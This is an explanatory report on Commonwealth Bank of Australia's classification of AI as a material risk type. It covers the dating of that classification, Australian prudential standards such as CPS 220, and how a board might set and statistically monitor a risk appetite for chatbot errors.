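# Commonwealth Bank's classification of AI as a material risk

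## What did Commonwealth Bank disclose, and when did the classification begin?

On 5 February 2026, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CBA) released *Our Approach to Adopting AI*, a nineteen-page report on how it develops, buys and supervises artificial intelligence. In the report, CBA classes AI as a "material risk type". CBA is Australia's largest bank. It reports about 16 million customers, employs the equivalent of more than 37,000 full-time staff in Australia, and owns ASB, a bank in New Zealand.

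The term "material risk" comes from bank supervision and means a risk that a bank considers large enough to need its own requirements and yearly attention from the board. Unpaid loans and cyber attacks are familiar examples. In Australia, classifying a risk as material also creates legal duties.

The bank presented the report as an answer to questions from staff, customers and the wider community. Its press release, *CommBank releases Australian-first report outlining how it is adopting AI* (2026), describes it as the first Australian bank to publish an account of this kind. Much of the report is about how the bank uses AI. Its models screen an average of 80 million events a day, such as payments and password resets, for signs of fraud. A chatbot called Ceba helps customers with more than 200 tasks in the banking app. Compass AI, an assistant for the staff who serve business customers, has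 answered over 500,000 questions since July 2024. Another model reads the messages that people attach to payments and finds more than 3,600 cases of abuse a year. The report covers the structure of committees and responsibilities on one page, which includes a single sentence on the classification. The press release lists more than a dozen other highlights but does not mention the classification.

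### The terms

A large bank sorts its risks into categories so that each one has an owner, a policy and some kind of limit. The Risk Management Framework (RMF) consists of the systems, structures, policies, processes and people with which the bank identifies, measures, limits and reports its risks. A material risk type is a category within that framework that the bank judges could significantly affect it. Each material risk type has its own specific framework or requirements, according to Commonwealth Bank's *2025 Annual Review* (2025).

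Risk appetite is the amount and kind of risk that the board will accept in pursuing the bank's strategy. The board records it in the Risk Appetite Statement (RAS), which it reviews and approves every year.

Lending to property developers shows how these parts work together. Developers tend to get into trouble at the same time, when prices fall, so a bank that has lent them too much can lose a great deal in one year. Suppose a board wants this business because it is profitable, but only up to a point. That limited willingness is part of its appetite for credit risk, the risk that borrowers fail to repay. The board writes it into the RAS as a risk tolerance, a maximum of, say, 10 per cent of all lending. Staff measure the share every month as a key risk indicator, a regularly tracked measure with a warning level. At 9 per cent, it triggers an alert to management while there is still time to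 turn away new applications.

The percentages are illustrative, but the mechanism exists at Commonwealth Bank. Australia's banking supervisor, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), requires banks to publish regular disclosures about their capital and risks. These are known as Pillar 3 reports, after the third part of the international Basel rules. In its most recent full-year report, *Basel III Pillar 3 Capital Adequacy and Risk Disclosures* (2026), Commonwealth Bank states that its policies include limits for individual borrowers, groups of related borrowers, industry sectors and geography.

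The bank may also use a statistical model to estimate how likely each developer is to default when it decides on their loan. If the model is wrong, or if staff use it for loans it wasn't built to assess, the bank will take on more risk than it realises. This is an example of model risk, the risk of loss or harm from errors in a model or from its misuse. The bank's Pillar 3 report lists model risk as a form of operational risk, alongside fraud, technology failures and problems with suppliers, but does not define it.

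Model risk and AI risk overlap but are not the same. A credit model that contains no AI can be badly wrong, and an AI application can do harm even when its model performs as intended, for example if an outside supplier mishandles the customer data that passes through the application.

The bank governs what it calls "AI Systems", a term whose definition it drew from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). An AI System is a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The classification therefore covers more than generative AI. The definition includes the parts of Ceba that run on a large language model, the kind of AI that generates text, and also the Customer Engagement Engine, a machine-learning system that the bank launched in 2015 to make its contacts with customers more timely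 and relevant.

### What the bank wrote and what iTnews reported

Commonwealth Bank states that "AI is a material risk type under the RMF." It adds that "The Board sets risk appetite annually for all material risks" and that its policies for managing AI risk are reviewed periodically. The bank does not explain in the report what makes a risk type material or why it judged AI to be one, and it does not publish the risk appetite that the board has set.

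The sentence became news on the afternoon of the release, when Juha Saarinen of iTnews, an Australian technology news site, opened the article *CBA sets up dedicated AI risk committee for governance* with it. According to Saarinen, the classification means that the board issues annual risk appetite statements covering the bank's use of AI, as it does for lending and liquidity.

The first part of this is a fair inference. If the board sets an appetite for every material risk, and AI is a material risk, then the board sets an appetite for AI. The Pillar 3 report also supports it, because Commonwealth Bank lists "defined AI risk indicators" in the risk appetite statement (RAS) among its controls. One small correction is that the bank describes a single RAS for the whole group, which covers AI among other subjects, rather than a separate statement for AI.

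The comparison with lending and liquidity is iTnews's own. It holds as a description of procedure, because credit risk, liquidity risk and AI risk all have indicators in the same board-approved document, but the bank discloses much less about the AI indicators. For lending, it describes limits by borrower, sector and country. For liquidity, the risk of being unable to pay what it owes when it falls due, it monitors its position daily and publishes the ratio of its liquid assets to the cash that would flow out over thirty days of severe stress. That ratio averaged 132 per cent in the June quarter of 2026. For AI, the bank has disclosed only that indicators exist, without naming any or giving figures. It may have a ceiling on AI use comparable to its ceiling on loans to developers, but it has not published one.

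The bank's earlier publications rule out the timing most people would infer from the iTnews article, which is that the classification and the dedicated committee both date from early 2026 or not long before. The article says the bank "has classified" AI as a material risk and, in doing so, has established the committee, and the headline describes the bank as setting it up.

### Dating the classification

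The February report describes the position at 31 December 2025, so the classification existed by then. The report's timeline of the bank's work on AI since 2015 lists partnerships, toolkits, training programmes and the bank's position in an index of AI maturity among banks, but not the classification.

In August 2025, six months before the iTnews report, Commonwealth Bank had already published most of what iTnews treated as new. Its *2025 Full Year Basel III Pillar 3 Disclosure* (2025) has a separate entry for AI risk in the chapter on material risk types. The entry names the AI Risk Committee, the management-level body that oversees the bank's AI risk framework, so the committee in the iTnews headline had existed for at least six months. The entry also lists AI risk indicators in the RAS among the controls.

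Commonwealth Bank had already listed AI as a material risk a year earlier. Its *2024 Annual Report* (2024), published in August 2024, includes AI among ten "Material risks". The bank said it was putting extra effort into mitigating these risks because of how they could affect the bank, its customers, its shareholders and the community. The same page also includes AI in the full set of risk types in the RMF. The board approves that set, so the directors had approved AI as a risk type by August 2024.

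A second clue is that the bank wrote in its annual report for July 2023 to June 2024 that "a new appetite measure was introduced" that year, in response to the risks and opportunities of AI, to give transparency and governance over its use. The board therefore gained a separate measure of its appetite for AI at about that time, well over a year before the date to which the February 2026 report applies.

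The classification was in place by August 2024 and may have begun earlier. The bank said in 2024 that the appetite measure was new, but it did not say that AI was new to the list of material risks, so the listing could be older than the measure. None of these publications gives the date of the board's decision. The February 2026 disclosure came later and was more widely noticed.

Commonwealth Bank listed AI as a material risk before it announced a partnership with OpenAI and expanded another with Anthropic in 2025, so the classification was not a reaction to either announcement. The OpenAI partnership included a rollout of ChatGPT Enterprise to the bank's staff. The bank had also rolled out Compass AI in July 2024, a month before the annual report, but it has drawn no connection between that rollout and the classification.

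Commonwealth Bank's timeline does date the earlier steps. In 2019 the bank took part in a government pilot that helped shape Australia's AI Ethics Principles. Its test case was Bill Sense, an app feature that predicts a customer's upcoming bills. In 2021–2022 it made a senior person accountable for the AI risk framework and released a model risk framework that set out controls for AI. In 2023 it began to implement a Group AI Policy, with a set of principles to supplement its existing rules, and built a toolkit to help developers with issues such as fairness and explaining a model's outputs. The bank seems to have first managed AI risk mainly as a kind of model risk, and only later given AI its own policy. It may have listed AI as a material risk after the policy, but that is a guess from the sequence, since the listing has no start date.

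The timeline appears to include a "dedicated governance forum" in 2024 to oversee the development of the AI risk framework. The entry falls between a 2023 index ranking and several projects that the bank elsewhere dates to the Australian spring of 2024. The bank does not name the forum. It may well be the AI Risk Committee, which has a very similar purpose, but it could also be the Generative AI Council, which the bank listed in August 2025 among the committees with a part in strategic risk. A year later the list no longer included the council but still included the AI Risk Committee.

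### From operational risk to strategic risk

Commonwealth Bank also changed how it categorised AI risk between 2024 and 2025. Its August 2024 annual report listed AI as an operational risk, alongside cyber security, data management, fraud and model risk. Operational risks arise when internal processes, people or systems fail. Most people would expect to find AI in this category, since an AI system might give a customer a wrong answer or a fraud model might block the wrong payment.

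The Pillar 3 report of August 2025 lists AI under strategic risk instead of operational risk. The bank defines strategic risk as the risk of destroying value, or creating less than planned, because of changes inside or outside the organisation. It defined AI risk as the risk of failing to carry out its strategy, or of losing competitive advantage, through a failure to deliver AI systems "responsibly and/or in a timely manner". The definition was the same in August 2026. The bank probably moved AI from operational to strategic risk, since the annual report and the Pillar 3 report describe the same framework, though the two reports could just sort risks differently.

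Commonwealth Bank's definition of AI risk covers both using AI carelessly and adopting it too slowly. A bank that releases a careless chatbot runs AI risk under this wording, and so does a bank so careful with its chatbot that a competitor releases one first. The definition covers harm to customers only through the word "responsibly", but some of that harm also belongs to other categories. A privacy breach caused by an AI system would also fall under compliance risk, and a system failure under operational risk. The 2024 annual report, which still listed AI among the operational risks, also emphasized the benefits of adopting it. In describing the context for cyber security, the report named disruption and the loss of confidential data. The matching entry for AI was mostly about better customer experiences and simpler processes, and added that the bank was mindful of the need to manage potential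 risks, without naming any.

The move also makes the nine-word sentence of February 2026 slightly less exact than it looks. The chapter on material risk types in the 2026 Pillar 3 report has six main entries: credit, market, liquidity, operational, compliance and strategic risk. AI is one of three "sub-risk types" under strategic risk, together with capital adequacy risk and environmental and social risk. AI is a material risk type in the sense that it has its own definition, policy, indicators and committee, but the bank classifies it a level below credit risk, which the comparison with lending might obscure.

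In 2024, the bank listed generative AI as an emerging risk, although its board had accepted AI in general as a material risk. The bank defined emerging risks as new or changing risks that could affect it in the medium to longer term, beyond twelve months, but that call for action now. The list also included quantum computing and the growing sophistication of cyber threats.

### What the report leaves out

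In a note at the back of the February report, Commonwealth Bank excludes employees' use of AI and the AI assistants that employees create for internal use. The bank reported in its 2025 annual review that it had given more than 17,500 of its people access to Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. The ChatGPT Enterprise rollout was in addition to this. An employee who pastes a customer's details into a general-purpose assistant, or relies on its summary of a policy, creates a risk outside the report's scope.

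The boundary is also somewhat blurred. Compass AI is a tool that employees use, yet the bank describes it in the report, presumably because the bank built or commissioned it as a system for a defined purpose. The report would not cover an assistant that a single team put together for its own convenience, even if it did much the same job. The exclusion applies to the report, not necessarily to the risk framework. The bank may well govern employees' use of AI under the same policies and risk appetite, but the report does not describe how it does so.

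The other large limit is that the report covers only CBA and its overseas branches, not its subsidiaries, which the bank warns may take different approaches to AI in response to local conditions and regulation. This probably explains most of a discrepancy in the customer numbers. The 16 million in the report are customers of CBA and of Bankwest, one of its Australian brands, while the annual review's figure of more than 18 million is for the whole group, including ASB in New Zealand. The New Zealand business, which is mostly ASB, brought in 12 per cent of group profit in the 2025 financial year, so the report does not cover the AI practices of a fairly substantial bank.

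The bank's Pillar 3 reports cover CBA and its subsidiaries, and the AI indicators they mention belong to the group's RAS. The classification therefore seems to apply across the group, even though the lifecycle checks and toolkits in the February report may not. The Pillar 3 reports also have more formal standing. APRA requires them, the board authorised the release of the 2026 edition, and the auditor PwC carried out assurance procedures on it. *Our Approach to Adopting AI* describes more fully how the bank manages AI, but the bank mentions no outside assurance for it.

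## What must an Australian bank do once it calls a risk material?

APRA's *Prudential Standard CPS 220 Risk Management* requires an Australian bank that judges a risk to be material to set a limit on that risk, write down how it manages the risk, keep the board informed and vouch for its controls to APRA every year. APRA issued the standard under the Banking Act 1959, and banks must comply with it. The current text took effect on 1 July 2019, before banks had chatbots built on large language models, and does not mention AI.

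### Which risks count as material

APRA defines material risks as those that could have a material impact, financial or non-financial, on the bank or on the interests of its depositors. It gives no threshold in dollars or customers, so each bank has to use its own judgement.

APRA requires every bank's risk management framework to address credit, market and investment, liquidity, insurance and operational risk, along with the risks that arise from the bank's own strategy and business plan. The framework must also cover any other risk that could have a material impact, alone or in combination with others.

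AI is not on the list, and CPS 220 does not require a bank to give it a category. APRA's accompanying practice guide lets banks organise risk management in the way that best suits their business, as long as they meet the standard. One bank could treat a faulty chatbot as an operational risk, and another could create a separate category for AI. Commonwealth Bank has listed AI under two different headings since 2024.

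Commonwealth Bank could hardly have left AI out, though, because its strategy includes "leading in technology and AI" and the risks of a bank's strategy are on APRA's compulsory list. Leaving a risk out would not protect a bank either. It must notify APRA within ten business days of learning that its framework did not adequately address a material risk, even if it had failed to recognise that risk.

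The choice of category still matters because APRA imposes several duties for each material risk. AI needs its own limit if it is a material risk in its own right, whereas a limit on operational risk may be enough if AI is only part of that risk. Commonwealth Bank's wording in February suggests that the duties apply to AI directly, but its listing of AI as a sub-type of strategic risk makes this uncertain. The bank has not explained how it interprets the standard on this point.

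### What the board has to approve

Under CPS 220, a bank's risk appetite statement (RAS) must state how much risk the bank is prepared to accept and, for each material risk, the maximum level at which it will operate, expressed as a limit. The RAS must also explain how the bank makes sure each limit is appropriate, based on how likely the risk is to materialise and how much damage a breach would do. It must set out how the bank monitors the limits, what it does after a breach, and when and how the board will review the limits.

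A bank can base such estimates on decades of default data for loans to property developers, but it has no comparable record for generative AI, so any limit on AI risk will rely more on judgement. APRA partly allows for this by requiring the board to recognise the uncertainties, limitations and assumptions in how the bank measures each material risk.

The bank's disclosures don't show whether it has set a limit on AI risk. If AI is a material risk in the sense of CPS 220, these rules require the RAS to contain a limit for it, not only the indicators that the bank has disclosed. The public cannot see that limit, but APRA can, because a bank must send it the RAS within ten business days of the board's approval, both on adoption and after any material revision.

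APRA does not set an interval for reviewing the RAS, so the yearly cycle that iTnews described is the bank's own choice. APRA does require banks to review their business plans at least once a year, and an annual review of risk appetite fits that schedule.

The board must approve that business plan, which looks at least three years ahead, and the bank must work out how changes to the plan affect its risks. For example, a bank that planned to let AI agents make payments for customers would have to consider the risks at the planning stage. The board also approves a risk management strategy, which describes each material risk and how the bank manages it. Commonwealth Bank calls its version the Group Risk Management Approach and says the board last reviewed it in December 2025.

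### Policies, reporting and independent staff

Below these documents, a bank needs policies for identifying material risks, testing the controls on them and escalating serious incidents. It must track when it last revised each policy, when the next review is due and who is responsible for it.

A bank's required policies must include a process for validating and approving models that measure components of risk, such as a model that estimates a developer's chance of default. This requirement doesn't cover a chatbot that explains how to replace a lost card, so a bank that validates one before launch does so because of other rules or its own policy.

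The bank's information systems must give directors and senior managers regular, accurate and timely reports on all material risks, including prompt reports of any breach of a limit. A bank can report on its lending risk largely by adding up its loans, but to report on the combined risk of its AI systems, it would presumably first need a reliable list of the ones it uses.

APRA also requires an operationally independent risk function under a chief risk officer, who cannot be the chief executive, the chief financial officer or the head of internal audit. This function must have access to every part of the bank that could generate material risk, including IT systems and the resources for developing them. A business unit therefore can't deny risk staff access to an AI system on the grounds that it is still under development.

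The parent bank must apply these requirements across its group, including to subsidiaries that APRA does not regulate. Commonwealth Bank was free to leave ASB out of its February report on AI, but CPS 220 requires its board to have a group-wide view of every material risk.

### Reviews, notices and the annual declaration

Internal or external auditors must review the framework at least once a year. They check whether the bank complies with it and whether it is effective, and report to the board's audit committee. At least every three years, trained people who are independent of the bank's operations must carry out a more comprehensive review. Their assessment must include whether the framework still suits the current business plan and has adequate resources. For example, they might examine whether it still suits a bank that has moved much of its customer service to AI since the last review.

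The board must also make a risk management declaration to APRA every year, signed by the chair of the board and the chair of its risk committee. Commonwealth Bank's governance page lists Paul O'Malley and Rob Whitfield in those roles. The declaration is due within three or four months of the end of the financial year, depending on the type of institution. The directors state that, to the best of their knowledge and after appropriate enquiries, the bank's systems for managing material risks are appropriate, its controls are working effectively, and it has complied with every measure and control in its risk management strategy. Each statement is qualified by the words "in all material respects", so a minor lapse does not make the declaration false.

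If the bank has significantly breached the framework or materially deviated from it, the directors must qualify the declaration by describing what happened and how the bank will fix it. The bank must also notify APRA within ten business days of becoming aware of such a breach.

Suppose a bank writes in its risk management strategy that an independent reviewer tests every higher-risk AI system before launch. APRA does not require this test. But if staff then launch several systems without it, and the lapse is significant, the bank must notify APRA and the directors must qualify their declaration. The directors therefore have to vouch for a control that the bank adopted voluntarily. This may be the most important legal effect of bringing AI into the formal framework, and it gives a bank a reason to be careful about what it writes there.

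APRA can respond to weak risk management by making a bank hold more capital. In 2018 it added $1 billion to Commonwealth Bank's capital requirement after an inquiry into the bank's governance, culture and accountability.

### What Commonwealth Bank chose to do

Several of the arrangements that Commonwealth Bank describes go beyond the minimum in CPS 220, or are one of several ways to meet it.

| Subject | What APRA requires | What Commonwealth Bank does |
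|---|---|---|
| Category | Address every material risk somewhere in the framework | Lists AI by name, currently under strategic risk |
| Risk appetite | A limit for each material risk, with no fixed interval for review | The board reviews and approves the RAS every year |
| Policy | Policies and procedures for managing material risks | Has a separate Group AI Policy, which the board itself approves |
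| Oversight | An independent risk function under a chief risk officer | Adds an AI Risk Committee, and senior "Risk Stewards" for the material risk types |
| Three-yearly review | Independent reviewers, who may be internal or external | Uses an external reviewer |
| Disclosure | Send the RAS to APRA | Also publishes a report on its use of AI, without the limits |

CPS 220 requires the bank to keep a limit on any material risk, but the bank could drop the AI Risk Committee if it still managed the risk adequately and amended its own documents.

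### Buying AI from outside suppliers

Commonwealth Bank's AI partners include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and outside suppliers provide much of its AI computing power. CPS 230, APRA's operational risk standard, is therefore at least as relevant to the bank's AI as CPS 220. It has been in force since 1 July 2025. Star (2025) explained in *CPS 230 Compliance*, written for the law firm MinterEllison, that the standard requires banks to regularly assess and monitor their outside providers. The transition period for older contracts has ended, according to Lagonsin (2026) in *Vanta launches CPS 230 support for Australian firms*, so the standard now also covers agreements with material service providers that banks signed before it took effect.

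A material service provider is one that a bank relies on for a critical operation, or that exposes the bank to material operational risk. The bank must keep a register of these providers, have a formal agreement with each and manage the risks from their own suppliers. Critical operations include payments, deposits and customer enquiries, unless a bank can justify leaving one out. A company whose language model answers most of a bank's customer enquiries could therefore be a material service provider, though one whose model helps the marketing team draft emails probably isn't. Commonwealth Bank has not disclosed whether it classifies OpenAI or Anthropic as a material service provider.

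Commonwealth Bank reports that suppliers who help to develop, deliver or support an AI System must go through onboarding checks, and that it reassesses them at routine reviews or when a service changes materially. The second trigger is hard to apply to AI because a supplier may replace the model behind a service several times a year, and the new version may answer the same question differently under the same contract and price. The bank does not say in the report whether it counts a new model version as a material change.

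CPS 234 covers information security. ServiceNow, a software company that supplies regulated firms, summarises the main duties on its website. A bank must define who is responsible for security, maintain a security capability that matches the threats it faces, test its controls and promptly notify APRA of material incidents. These duties extend to information that suppliers hold, so a bank that sends customer data to an outside AI model must assess the supplier's security, even if the supplier is a large technology company.

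A single failure can trigger several of these rules. If a flaw in a supplier's model exposed customers' account details through a bank's chatbot, and the bank shut the chatbot down for two days, the bank would have 72 hours to notify APRA of a material security incident under CPS 234. If the shutdown also disrupted customer enquiries for longer than the maximum the board had approved, the bank would have to notify APRA within 24 hours under CPS 230. If the bank then found that it had never assessed the supplier, in significant breach of its own framework, it would have ten business days to report that under CPS 220. The supplier's contract might entitle the bank to compensation, but the bank would still owe these duties to APRA.

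### Which executives are accountable

The Financial Accountability Regime places duties on named people. It has applied to banks since March 2024, and APRA runs it jointly with ASIC, the conduct regulator. A bank must register its directors and most senior executives as "accountable persons", including the chief executive and the executives in charge of areas such as risk management, operations, information technology and compliance. The original list of prescribed responsibilities has no entry for AI, so responsibility for an AI system will usually fall to someone in one of these roles or to the person who runs the business unit that uses it.

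Accountable persons must act with honesty, integrity, due skill, care and diligence, and deal openly with the regulators. They must take reasonable steps to prevent events that would damage the bank's prudential standing or lead to a material breach of certain financial laws. An executive who fails in these duties can lose part of their bonus, and the regulators can disqualify them from such roles.

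The words "reasonable steps" mean that an executive is not automatically at fault when an AI system goes wrong. A technology chief who had a supplier's model tested, restricted what it could do and acted on early complaints would have a good defence even if the model later caused harm. Relying on a sales presentation to approve the model would not be enough. The supplier's staff are not accountable persons of the bank, so the bank's executives can't transfer their own duties to the supplier by contract.

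Commonwealth Bank states that its board holds the chief executive and the Executive Leadership Team accountable for managing AI risks and opportunities. This internal arrangement does not identify which executive answers to the regulators for which part of AI. The bank's AI principles also call for a named employee to be accountable for each AI System, but that employee may be far too junior for the regime to cover.

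### Changes in 2025 and 2026

APRA had not replaced the 2019 text of CPS 220 by August 2026. A footnote in that text still refers banks to CPS 231, an outsourcing standard that CPS 230 has replaced, as S&P Global's *CPS230* (2024) explains.

The main reform is a new governance standard for boards, CPS 510. APRA finalised it on 26 November 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2028, according to APRA's *Changes to governance* (2026). Boards had complained that compliance took up too much of their time. In response, APRA's *Governance Review Consultation Paper* (2026) proposed to let them delegate non-core duties, including duties under other prudential standards, to committees or senior managers. The final standard also allows more delegation. The full board will probably still set the appetite for AI risk, because APRA wants boards to concentrate on strategy and risk, and the consultation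 paper gives AI as an example of where strong boards define risk appetite.

APRA and ASIC are also trying to reduce the paperwork required by the Financial Accountability Regime. In June 2026 they proposed three changes to how firms track and report accountability (Libatique, 2026, *APRA, ASIC move to shrink FAR's administrative footprint*).

APRA has so far relied on existing rules for AI. It wrote to the firms it regulates on 30 April 2026, and CyberImpact, a cyber risk blog, quotes APRA member Therese McCarthy Hockey as saying that "we are not proposing to introduce additional requirements at this stage". She added that APRA expected firms to become significantly better at monitoring and controlling the technology they use. *APRA sharpens insurer scrutiny on AI, cyber and climate risk* (Cueto, 2026) reports that APRA's corporate plan, published in August, provides for closer scrutiny of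 AI governance. A bank can therefore expect questions from APRA about AI even if it does not list AI as a separate risk.

### What the bank reported in 2026

Commonwealth Bank's *2026 Annual Review* (2026) divides the bank's material risks into strategic, financial and non-financial risks. The bank's grouping does not appear in CPS 220. Credit risk, for example, is a financial risk, and AI is a strategic risk if the bank follows the grouping in its Pillar 3 report. The leadership team and the board review the bank's risk management framework every year. The bank states that it manages AI risks through this existing framework and its supporting policies, which is all that CPS 220 requires.

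In the same review, O'Malley writes that the annual declaration to APRA helps the board identify material risks where the bank needs to strengthen its approach. He lists cyber security, operational resilience, fraud and scams, and financial crime compliance as the areas of focus, but not AI.

AI's absence from the list doesn't show that the board no longer considers it material. The list covers areas where the bank needs to improve, and it also omits credit risk, although lending is the bank's main business. O'Malley writes that the areas "include" these four, so there may be others. Some AI problems would also fall under the areas he names. Criminals use AI to write scams, an attack on an AI system is a cyber security problem, and the failure of an AI supplier could test the bank's operational resilience.

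The omission is weak evidence that the directors saw no shortcoming in AI as pressing as those in the four named areas. That could be because the controls on AI work well, or because the bank does not yet have good enough measures to show where they fail. The declaration covers the controls on all material risks. If AI is one of them, the two chairs vouched for the bank's AI controls when they signed the declaration, unless they qualified it. The bank has not published the declaration or said whether the directors qualified it.

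## How can a board set a risk appetite for AI?

A board can set a risk appetite for AI with the same tools it uses for lending, although measuring the risk is the hard part with AI. The tools are a written statement, limits, indicators and a plan for when an indicator gets too high.

Commonwealth Bank does not appear to have published the wording of its risk appetite for AI or any of the related limits. However, its general process for setting risk appetite is public, and there is a growing amount of public guidance on how boards should apply such a process to AI.

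### From a sentence to a limit

The Financial Stability Board coordinates the work of national financial authorities. Its non-binding consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), encourages boards to consider AI when they set risk appetite and tolerance.

The board starts by stating its appetite in words, as in this invented example: "We have a low appetite for AI that misleads customers, and a moderate appetite for AI experiments that involve only our staff." This gives managers a direction, but they could easily disagree about what "low" means.

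A board can also ban some uses of AI. The Financial Stability Board gives the example of fully automated decisions in critical business areas. A ban is the simplest limit because nobody has to estimate an error rate, but the bank still needs to know where it is using AI.

For permitted uses, the board needs to set a tolerance. It might decide that at most 0.5 per cent of a chatbot's answers may contain claims that the bank's published information does not support. The monthly share of unsupported answers then becomes the key risk indicator, with a warning level of, say, 0.3 per cent. A chatbot can get worse overnight when a supplier changes the model, whereas a loan book usually deteriorates over months. An AI indicator may therefore need a wider gap between the warning level and the limit, or more frequent measurement.

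The board then delegates, and Commonwealth Bank applies its risk appetite statement to daily decisions through policies, delegated authority and limits. Committees in the business units oversee their own AI uses, incidents and controls. If the board sets one limit for the whole group, somebody has to divide it up, because an average can hide a bad system. Suppose one chatbot gives 200,000 answers a month and 0.3 per cent are unsupported, while a smaller one gives 5,000 and 4 per cent are unsupported. The combined rate is 0.39 per cent, which is within the limit despite the smaller chatbot's much higher rate.

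The last step is escalation. When the indicator crosses the warning level, the chatbot's owner might have to find the cause and report to the business unit's risk committee. A breach of the limit might go to senior executives and the board's risk committee, and the bank might switch the chatbot back to prewritten answers until it has fixed the problem. In its April letter to the firms it regulates, APRA (2026) asked boards for "clearly defined triggers" that allow timely action when AI does not work as expected. It makes sense to agree on these triggers in advance, since a team that has spent a year building a chatbot will be reluctant to turn it off.

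### Why lending and liquidity are easier to limit

Credit risk has an agreed unit of failure, the default. According to Commonwealth Bank's *Pillar 3 Report* (2026), a borrower is in default when a payment is at least 90 days late, or when the bank considers the borrower unlikely to repay in full without steps such as selling the collateral. Staff can count defaults, compare them across years and work out how much each one cost. The bank has more than $1 trillion in loans and other receivables, so even a low default rate gives it many cases to learn from.

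Boards setting an appetite for liquidity risk can start from standard ratios, such as the Basel minimum of 100 per cent for the thirty-day liquidity ratio. Commonwealth Bank also uses stress tests to calibrate its risk appetite and limits. Some of these are reverse stress tests, in which staff start from an extreme outcome and look for events that could cause it. For market risk, the bank can check its models' loss estimates against hypothetical daily profits and losses.

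These numbers still depend on judgement. At the end of 2025, the bank was adding $8.0 billion to its risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital it must hold, as an adjustment related to its model of Australian mortgage defaults. But the bank could at least express the adjustment in a unit that its board, investors and APRA all understand.

AI risk has no standard event to count, as credit risk has loan defaults. An invented loan condition, a biased credit decision and a leaked document are all AI failures, but a combined count of them means little. Records of AI failures are also short. According to Bloomberg's *Australian regulators working with banks to monitor AI adoption* (2024), the Reserve Bank of Australia found "limited relevant experience to draw on" in judging how AI risks might interact with other risks to the financial system. Banks have learned more about individual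 AI systems since then, but a year of data on a chatbot may cover several different models.

Another problem is that severe failures may be too rare to appear in the records. A chatbot with a low monthly error rate might give harmless wrong answers every day, but once in several years cause a large loss by giving thousands of customers the same bad advice.

The overlap between AI and other risk categories also makes losses easy to miscount. For example, the Actuaries Institute and UTS Human Technology Institute's *AI Risk Management in the Financial Services Sector* (2026), a guide for Australian firms, treats an attack on a chatbot through hidden or malicious instructions as a cyber risk. A bank that records such a loss under both AI and cyber risk will overstate its total, while the loss will go uncounted if the AI and cyber teams each leave it to the other. A board therefore has to decide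 which limit each kind of failure counts against before it can tell whether the bank is within its appetite.

### A worked example

The following figures are invented and do not describe Ceba, Commonwealth Bank's chatbot. Suppose a chatbot gives 200,000 AI-generated answers a month. The board has set the limit for unsupported answers at 0.5 per cent, or 1,000 a month, and the warning level at 0.3 per cent, or 600 a month. Reviewers check a random sample of 2,000 answers and find nine unsupported, or 0.45 per cent.

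The reading is above the warning level, so the chatbot's owner has to investigate. It is also below the limit, but that is much weaker evidence than it looks, because another random sample from the same month could easily have contained five unsupported answers or fourteen. A Wilson interval shows how large this uncertainty is. It is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 per cent of samples, and it works better for small percentages than the usual plus-or-minus formula. With *p* as the observed rate, *n* as the sample size and *z* as 1.96, the two ends of the interval are:

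(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For nine unsupported answers in 2,000, the interval runs from about 0.24 to 0.85 per cent. The chatbot may have given anywhere from fewer than 500 to about 1,700 unsupported answers that month. The sample does not show whether the bank met its limit, and the true rate could even be below the warning level.

The board should therefore decide what it means to be within the limit. If only the observed rate has to be below 0.5 per cent, the chatbot passes. It fails if the whole interval has to be below 0.5 per cent, because a sample of 2,000 answers could then contain at most three unsupported ones. The second rule is safer for customers, but it would often fail a chatbot whose true rate is within the limit.

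A larger sample helps, although the required size grows very quickly as the observed rate approaches the limit. For a limit *L*, the upper end of the interval falls below *L* once the sample is larger than *z*²*L*(1 − *L*)/(*L* − *p*)². With a limit of 0.5 per cent, this gives:

| Observed rate of unsupported answers | Sample needed to show that the true rate is below 0.5% |
|---|---|
| 0.20% | About 2,100 |
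| 0.30% | About 4,800 |
| 0.40% | About 19,100 |
| 0.45% | About 76,400 |

Because the reviewers would be checking more than a quarter of the month's answers, a correction lowers the last figure to about 55,000. At two minutes per answer, that is still more than 1,800 hours of work. A bank whose chatbot is this close to its limit would probably do better to improve the chatbot than to measure it more precisely.

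Small samples also make the alarms unreliable. If the true rate were 0.25 per cent, a sample of 2,000 would give a reading above the warning level in about one month in four. If the true rate were 0.6 per cent, which is above the limit, the reading would be at or below 0.5 per cent in about one month in three. The board can reduce both kinds of error by combining three months of samples, but only if the chatbot has stayed the same. If the supplier changed the model in the second month, the combined figure would not be a reliable estimate for either version.

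Software could check all 200,000 answers, but it also makes mistakes. If it wrongly flagged just 0.5 per cent of the good answers, it would produce almost 1,000 false alarms a month, about as many as the number of unsupported answers the board allows. A sensible compromise is for software to look for suspicious answers every day and for people to check the ones it flags, along with a random sample that gives an unbiased estimate of the rate of unsupported answers. Daily checks also partly meet APRA's objection that sample-based and occasional checks are poorly suited to AI models that change and degrade over time. A monthly sample might not reveal a problem until four weeks after it began.

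The indicator counts an answer as supported if it agrees with the bank's published information, so a chatbot that repeats an out-of-date fee from the website passes the test. Checking a larger sample of answers would not fix this.

### Weighting errors by severity

An error rate counts all errors equally, but a board would care far more about some than others. Of the nine unsupported answers in the example, one might give the wrong closing time for a branch, while a more serious one might lead a customer in financial difficulty to believe that skipping a loan repayment has no consequences.

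One remedy is to weight each error, such as 1 point for a minor error and 20 for a serious one that could cost a customer a significant amount. A month with nine minor errors would score 9 points, while a month with seven minor errors and two serious ones would score 47, even though the error rate is 0.45 per cent in both. Directors should approve the weights, because choosing 20 points rather than 5 for a serious error is a decision about risk appetite.

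But weighting makes the sampling problem worse, because a few rare errors then determine most of the score. If one answer in 10,000 were seriously wrong, the chatbot would give about 20 such answers a month, but about four in five samples of 2,000 answers would contain none of them. By the same Wilson formula, even a sample with no serious errors is compatible with almost 400 of them a month.

A board would do better to set a separate limit for serious errors. Reviewers could check a much larger share of the answers about hardship, fraud and fees, where these errors are most likely, and use complaints and incident reports to find errors they missed. For the worst errors, a single confirmed case might be enough to trigger escalation. The Actuaries Institute and UTS Human Technology Institute similarly suggest that firms define in advance the critical failures that would justify taking a chatbot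 offline.

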